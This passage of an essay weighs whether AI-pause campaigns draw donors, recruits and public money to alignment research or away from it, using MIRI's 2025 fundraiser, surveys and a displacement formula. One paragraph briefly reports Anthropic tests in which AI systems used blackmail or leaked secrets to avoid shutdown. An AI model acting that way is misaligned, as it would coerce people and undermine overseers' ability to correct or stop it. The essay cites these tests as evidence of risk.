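Like Green-Lowe, the think tank's head wants to reverse the balance between governance researchers and advocates in the United States, so that there is at least one advocate, and perhaps three, for every researcher. The field could reach that ratio without moving anyone out of a laboratory. He bases his advice to technical researchers on the claim that advocacy is easier to learn than they think. He has seen people with technical backgrounds do very well at it, particularly alongside colleagues who know how institutions work.

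Comparative advantage explains why even a brilliant advocate may do better to stay in research. Suppose Anna could produce 10 units of research or 5 of advocacy in a year, and Ben could produce 4 of either. Anna is better at both, but she gives up two units of research for each unit of advocacy, while Ben gives up only one, so Ben should switch. A reader of the 2026 argument similarly suggested that a decent share of researchers below the top tier should move to advocacy if they are reasonably good at it and can find a position.

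Politicians often want to hear from senior researchers like Anna. At MIRI, the chief executive, the president and the governance researchers have done most of the talking to policymakers. Senior supervisors are scarce, and occasional briefings or testimony would let someone like Anna use her reputation while taking much less time away from supervision than a full-time campaign job.

Advocates also need research to cite. The think tank's head uses one paper in nearly all his presentations to policymakers. It describes Anthropic's tests in which AI systems used blackmail or leaked secrets to avoid being shut down. He considers it the best demonstration that today's most advanced systems could be dangerously misaligned. His example is a reason to keep funding research that produces clear demonstrations, but a much weaker reason to fund agent foundations, which is hard to explain to a minister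 in a half-hour meeting.

Other people fear that the call to switch will itself discourage researchers. A commenter on MIRI's change of strategy predicted that the change would win little political influence but would put people off technical work. That could do more damage than the loss of MIRI's own staff, because MIRI had inspired many people to enter the field. So far there is little sign of this in the number of MATS applicants, though some people who care about theory may have given up unnoticed.

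A critic of MIRI's decision on agent foundations described the aim as maximising the length of any delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights. This gives a rough test for an individual researcher. Suppose there are L researchers and T years left before AI becomes too capable to control. If one researcher leaves to campaign, alignment loses T years of that person's work. If their campaigning delays the deadline by d years, each of the others gains d years. Research comes out ahead if:

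(L − 1)d > T

With the 620 technical workers in the 2025 headcount and five years left, the time gained, d, has to be more than 5/619 of a year, or about three days. A researcher ten times as productive as average would have to gain about a month.

Few campaigners could show that they personally had delayed the whole industry by even a few hours, let alone three days. For each of the 79 advocates in the same headcount to meet that standard, they would together have to delay the industry by nearly eight months. The test also assumes that nobody replaces the researcher who leaves, that a delay at one company doesn't just let another catch up, and that researchers would be as productive in the extra time as they are now. It doesn't count any benefit of a pause apart from alignment research, so someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of what a pause is for would reject it.

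The required delay gets shorter as the number of researchers grows, because each extra day benefits more of them. A campaigner who hopes to gain time for alignment therefore has a reason to want a large research field. The required delay also shrinks as the deadline gets closer, to little more than a day if it is two years away. But a campaigner with only two years would probably also achieve less.

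## Whether campaigning brings in new donors and recruits

A campaign can make up for the donors and workers it takes from research by attracting donors, researchers or public money that AI safety would not otherwise have had. In the displacement formula, g is the new money a campaign raises and s is the share of it that goes to research. Campaigns have clearly attracted volunteers, but most of the large gifts still come from people who were funding AI safety before the campaigns began. Campaigns have plausibly also brought in researchers or government money, but this is hard to prove.

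### New donors

The best evidence that campaigns bring in donors would be a list of first-time donors that records what they had given to before and what made them start. Alignment research would benefit only if some of them also gave to research.

According to a July 2026 digest of the field's funders, AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly converted donors. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field. Good Ventures dates from 2011, Longview from 2018, and SFF and Macroscopic from 2019, so all four existed before the 2023 open letters about AI risk. The OpenAI Foundation's money comes from its stake in OpenAI rather than from a campaign.

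That is some evidence that publicity doesn't quickly produce large donors. But the digest lists institutions, so it would not include a newly worried millionaire who gives through an adviser such as Longview.

MIRI's fundraiser in December 2025 is a closer test. It began less than three months after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) estimates that about 350 people gave to MIRI, 195 of them for the first time. The new donors gave about $685,000, or 38% of the $1.8 million from individuals.

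The book may have prompted some of these gifts, but MIRI does not claim that it did. During the fundraiser, MIRI wrote that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, though it saw promising signs. Some of the new donors may also have been giving to other AI safety groups for years. About 71% of the money arrived on or after 25 December, and almost a third on the last day of the year. Tax deadlines and the expiry of SFF's matching offer probably explain this timing better than a book published in September. However, falling cryptocurrency prices may have hidden some of the book's effect on donors who hold cryptocurrency.

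Two much larger gifts followed early in 2026. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's target, and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Adding them to the December money gives the following breakdown:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0 million | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| SFF matching grant | $1.6 million | 10% |
| Individuals who had given to MIRI before | $1.1 million | 7% |
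| Individuals new to MIRI | $0.7 million | 4% |

Moskovitz and Tallinn, who funds SFF, supplied 71% of the money, and both had been funding AI safety for years. Even if all 195 new donors came because of the book, they gave only 4% of the money. If the anonymous donor was also new, the new donors' share could rise to 22%.

Moskovitz's $10 million went to MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, even though Habryka had listed it in 2024 among the groups that could no longer get Good Ventures' money. MIRI's reserves roughly tripled, so they should last well beyond the 20 months that the December fundraiser alone would have covered.

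A count of new donors would miss any extra money from existing donors. Moskovitz's $10 million may be an example, but it is unclear whether he added it to his planned AI safety giving or took it from other AI grants. Either way, little of it will reach alignment research directly, because most of MIRI's remaining research is about governance.

PauseAI's donor list is weaker evidence that campaigning brings in new money, since more than half of the money listed came from FLI. ControlAI would be a better test because Fournes puts its operating budget at about ten times PauseAI's, but ControlAI itself would have to ask its donors what they had funded before.

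### Why concern doesn't become money

In a US survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds of adults, equivalent to roughly 170 million people, supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. If one in 10,000 of those people gave $100 a year, they would provide $1.7 million, about what MIRI raised from individuals in December.

People can tell a pollster they support a pause and never think about it again. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a small pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% were more supportive of federal regulation. Only 21% were "much more concerned", and the pilot did not measure whether anyone later donated or changed career.

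Public warnings may have a weaker effect outside such experiments. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) says the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction was apparently the most successful attempt to win public and media attention, but finds little strong evidence that such efforts influenced the public. It argues that talking directly about extinction won't build the movement campaigners need. PauseAI seems to have accepted part of this advice, because it now runs a campaign that starts with people's fears for their jobs. People who join because of those fears might later fund work on extinction, but they might equally donate to groups concerned with jobs, such as trade unions.

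### Future researchers

The largest survey of how people entered the field gives most of the credit to student groups and careers advice. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which funds training and recruitment, asked 329 people in 2023 to name the four most important influences on their careers. The respondents either worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. An essay by a member of the team, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, gives the results:

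- University groups came first, with 25% of respondents naming them.
- 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, followed with 20%.
- Effective altruism conferences received 12%.
- Yudkowsky's writing received 11%, or 37 people.

No pause group or open letter is among the common answers. But the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before PauseAI existed or either of the 2023 letters was published, so it doesn't show whether campaigns have recruited researchers since then.

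The figures may also be biased toward projects that Coefficient funds, because its staff found some respondents through those projects and people may have thought of them because Coefficient was asking. The essay acknowledges both problems. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses the survey to argue that AI safety would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment, although 80,000 Hours itself came second in the results.

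Yudkowsky's 11% is the most encouraging figure for campaigners because it shows that one person's public writing can influence many careers. But most of that writing was not pause advocacy. It included essays on reasoning and a long Harry Potter story, which Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, read at 14.

The careers in the essay also suggest that a book can take years to lead someone into research. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, in his first week at university in 2015. He started doing safety research on the side in 2022 and founded Apollo Research after a fellowship in early 2023. Personal grants and that fellowship were also important to him, so the book wasn't the only cause. The first researchers influenced by *If Anyone Builds It* would start work in the early 2030s if they took as long. That would be too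 late for anyone who expects superhuman AI within five years, though readers who already have the skills could switch much faster.

Some experienced professionals are already trying to move into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with people trying to enter the field and seven with people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. Five interviewees said that growing public discussion of AI risk was reaching people outside the existing community. They also said that job losses in government, non-profits and large technology companies had left experienced people looking for meaningful work. Both were happening at once, so the interviews can't show how many people came because of the discussion. Most of the 18 would-be entrants had responded to an earlier article by the same interviewers, so they were unusually interested in the subject.

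Recruits also need to find jobs, and one organisation in the study had 670 applications for a single post. Yet interviewees said that jobs often stayed open for months. Many newcomers came from law, policy, operations and communications, so they are more likely to help run an alignment group than to do its research.

### Separating campaigns from the news about AI

A rise in applications after a campaign would not prove that the campaign caused it, because campaigns tend to happen when AI is already in the news. FLI published its letter calling for a six-month pause in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Someone who applied for an alignment course in April could have been reacting to either. Interest in AI was also rising where nobody was asking for a pause. Digital Watch's *Coursera attributes increase in signups to ChatGPT* reports that the head of Coursera, an online education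 company, gave ChatGPT much of the credit for the company's growth in 2023.

Applications to ordinary machine learning courses can serve as a comparison. Suppose applications to an alignment course rise from 1,000 to 2,000 after an open letter, while those to machine learning courses rise from 10,000 to 18,000. If general interest in AI would have raised both by 80% anyway, the alignment course would have had 1,800 applicants without the letter. The letter would then account for at most 200 of the 1,000 extra applicants, and other news about AI risk might have brought in some of those.

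Fellowship programmes have some of the data for this kind of test. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers the sixth to the tenth cohorts, the last of which ran in summer 2026. The data start too late to test the effect of the 2023 letters, but they cover the months before and after the 2025 book. For the tenth cohort, MATS also replaced separate reviews by each research stream with one central review. If that made applying easier, it could have raised the number of applicants without any change in public interest.

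Asking applicants what drew them in would be more direct, as long as the question separates a campaign from a new AI model or a friend's recommendation. A comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* mentions a survey that asked 70 people what had "converted" them, but the survey's organisers offered to share the results only privately. The Center for AI Safety could ask its newsletter subscribers a similar question. In *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, it invites the book's readers to subscribe, so it could find out how many later apply for research jobs.

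Even people who join after direct contact with a recruitment programme might have joined anyway. A 2022 alignment course had 342 participants, and the share working on AI safety rose from 5% before the course to 37% after it. That was about 105 extra people, but only about 20 of them seemed to have started directly because of the course. Crediting the course with all 105 would exaggerate its effect, and a campaign that takes credit for every worried scientist who has heard of it could exaggerate its own effect by at least as much.

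The course is also a benchmark for campaigns. It cost £440 per participant, or about £7,500 for each of the 20 people. At that price, PauseAI's income up to December 2025 would have paid for roughly 85 recruits. Recruiting fewer would weaken the claim that PauseAI's recruitment makes up for any resources it takes from research. It would not make PauseAI a failure, because recruiting researchers is not its purpose.

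PauseAI's volunteers more often describe coming to the campaign itself. One software developer became worried about AI through podcasts, then saw a video of a talk from PauseAI's first conference and joined. He quit his job and has volunteered full-time since March 2026, which gave PauseAI a worker without adding one to research or taking one from it. In his comment on the appeal by da Rui and Fournes, he says he couldn't work in AI safety but can organise events and do outreach.

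### Governments as funders of research

The UK AI Security Institute is the most important example of public funding for this research. It employs safety researchers and gives grants for alignment research elsewhere. To show that public alarm helped create it, we would want ministers' papers or testimony citing a letter, a protest or worried voters as a reason for the spending.

80,000 Hours is surely right to list the institute among the results of governments' attention to AI safety, but that attention could have come from campaigns, scientists' private advice or ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy claimed that its early funding had contributed to public awareness of AI risks and to the first steps to reduce them, and mentioned the Center for AI Safety as a grantee. If so, some of the credit belongs to a donor who was already in the field. Both organizations had an interest in believing that their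 work had succeeded.

The institute grew out of a taskforce for which the British government announced £100 million in April 2023. PauseAI held its first protest in May, with only a handful of people, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction at the end of that month, so neither can have prompted the funding. FLI's letter came out only a month before the announcement, which left little time for it to influence a spending decision. All three might have influenced the decision to turn the taskforce into an institute that November.

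If public alarm was responsible for even a small share of the institute's technical capacity, it helped research considerably. The 2025 headcount lists 50 technical workers at the institute, about 8% of the field's total, so a tenth of that capacity would be five workers. However, most of the credit would belong to the people behind the 2023 letters, not to PauseAI.

A later campaign may have helped the institute's researchers without raising any money. Sixty policymakers signed an open letter from PauseAI's British group to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to da Rui and Fournes, *TIME*'s article about the letter established for the first time that the company had not let the institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Public embarrassment is a believable reason for the change,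 but the only evidence for it is the order of events.

Governments sometimes act on AI without public pressure. The head of a French think tank, who otherwise supports PauseAI, pointed out that the US government banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public campaign. Fournes conceded that politicians can act without one, but said a lasting international agreement would need broader support, because the next administration can undo a decision that only a few people at the top wanted.

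Germany may provide a better test, because its government is still creating an AI security institute. A co-leader of PauseAI's German group says campaigners could help make it more useful for a pause than the British one. If they record their meetings and proposals, researchers should be able to see which proposals the government adopted. But an institute designed to verify a pause might spend little on alignment, so even a successful campaign could leave s close to zero.

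### PauseAI's claim to complement research

In a fundraising appeal, Da Rui and Fournes argue that PauseAI and the rest of the field cannot replace each other's work, because researchers and policy experts can't create an organised public.

They list five conditions for a pause: a public mandate, agreement among elites, enough political will in several major powers, a ready-to-use technical and governance framework, and the ability to exploit a sudden crisis. PauseAI says it mainly supplies the public mandate, the political will and the readiness for a crisis, while experts and policy groups supply the rest. The list is a reasonable argument that campaigners need governance researchers. Alignment research is not one of the conditions, though alignment researchers can lend authority to the warnings that persuade elites. Its main connection to a pause is that researchers would use the extra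 time.

The appeal also says that PauseAI might take money or attention that would do more good elsewhere, and that this "crowding out" is hard to observe. One warning sign it proposes is that PauseAI's money comes from the same pool as funding for other high-value work. By that test there is already some cause for concern, since FLI also funds governance research and has funded technical work. PauseAI says it tries to attract support that would not otherwise reach AI safety, and that it could scale back, hand over work or merge if a better use for the money appeared. PauseAI could make it much easier to check whether it attracts new support by publishing the share of its donors who had never funded AI safety before.

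### Donors who hold back

A pause group's public conduct can also deter donors. One commenter on PauseAI's appeal says that Elmore has repeatedly attacked him personally and that he would never give PauseAI US a dollar while she was associated with it. He also refuses to give to PauseAI while it shares the American group's name and its appeals don't explain how closely the two were once linked. PauseAI could therefore lose donations because of posts by someone it doesn't employ and whose leadership it no longer supports. He has still told some people that PauseAI US is a good match for their values.

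Another possible donor became more interested after spending a while reading Elmore's posts. He liked much of what she wrote and thought it useful for someone to confront people who work at AI companies. He was also looking for groups that would not soon receive large donations from Anthropic's employees, and her hostility to the company made PauseAI US seem likely to be one.

Other people have held off donating for different reasons. One thinks PauseAI's strategy is close to the best available but hasn't donated, mainly because PauseAI doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced AI. Someone who attended the London march was considering a donation but worried that PauseAI's speaker there hadn't mentioned extinction. A blunter message might persuade that person to give but put off other donors.

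*Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about *If Anyone Builds It*, describes a wider disagreement about how blunt to be. Moderates think a cautious message keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful wording and will respond to a clear warning. Each side could be right about its own audience, since the same book could attract hundreds of small donors and make a university less willing to work with its authors.

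Research loses only when donors who refuse to fund PauseAI leave the field altogether. If the commenter who objects to Elmore gives to a laboratory instead, research gains. The usual surveys would miss donors who leave, because they cover only people who stayed. In its report on its 2020 survey of people in the field, Coefficient acknowledged that its data were mostly about success stories.

Losing donors who work at AI companies would hurt the field most. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects much more money soon, both from Anthropic donors and from growing public awareness of the risks. If employees of AI companies planned to give research $100 million a year, and attacks on them drove 1% of that money out of AI safety, research would lose $1 million a year. That is more than PauseAI received from all its donors in its first three years. But an employee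 who resents PauseAI US can refuse to fund it and still give to a laboratory, so the actual loss to research may be far smaller.
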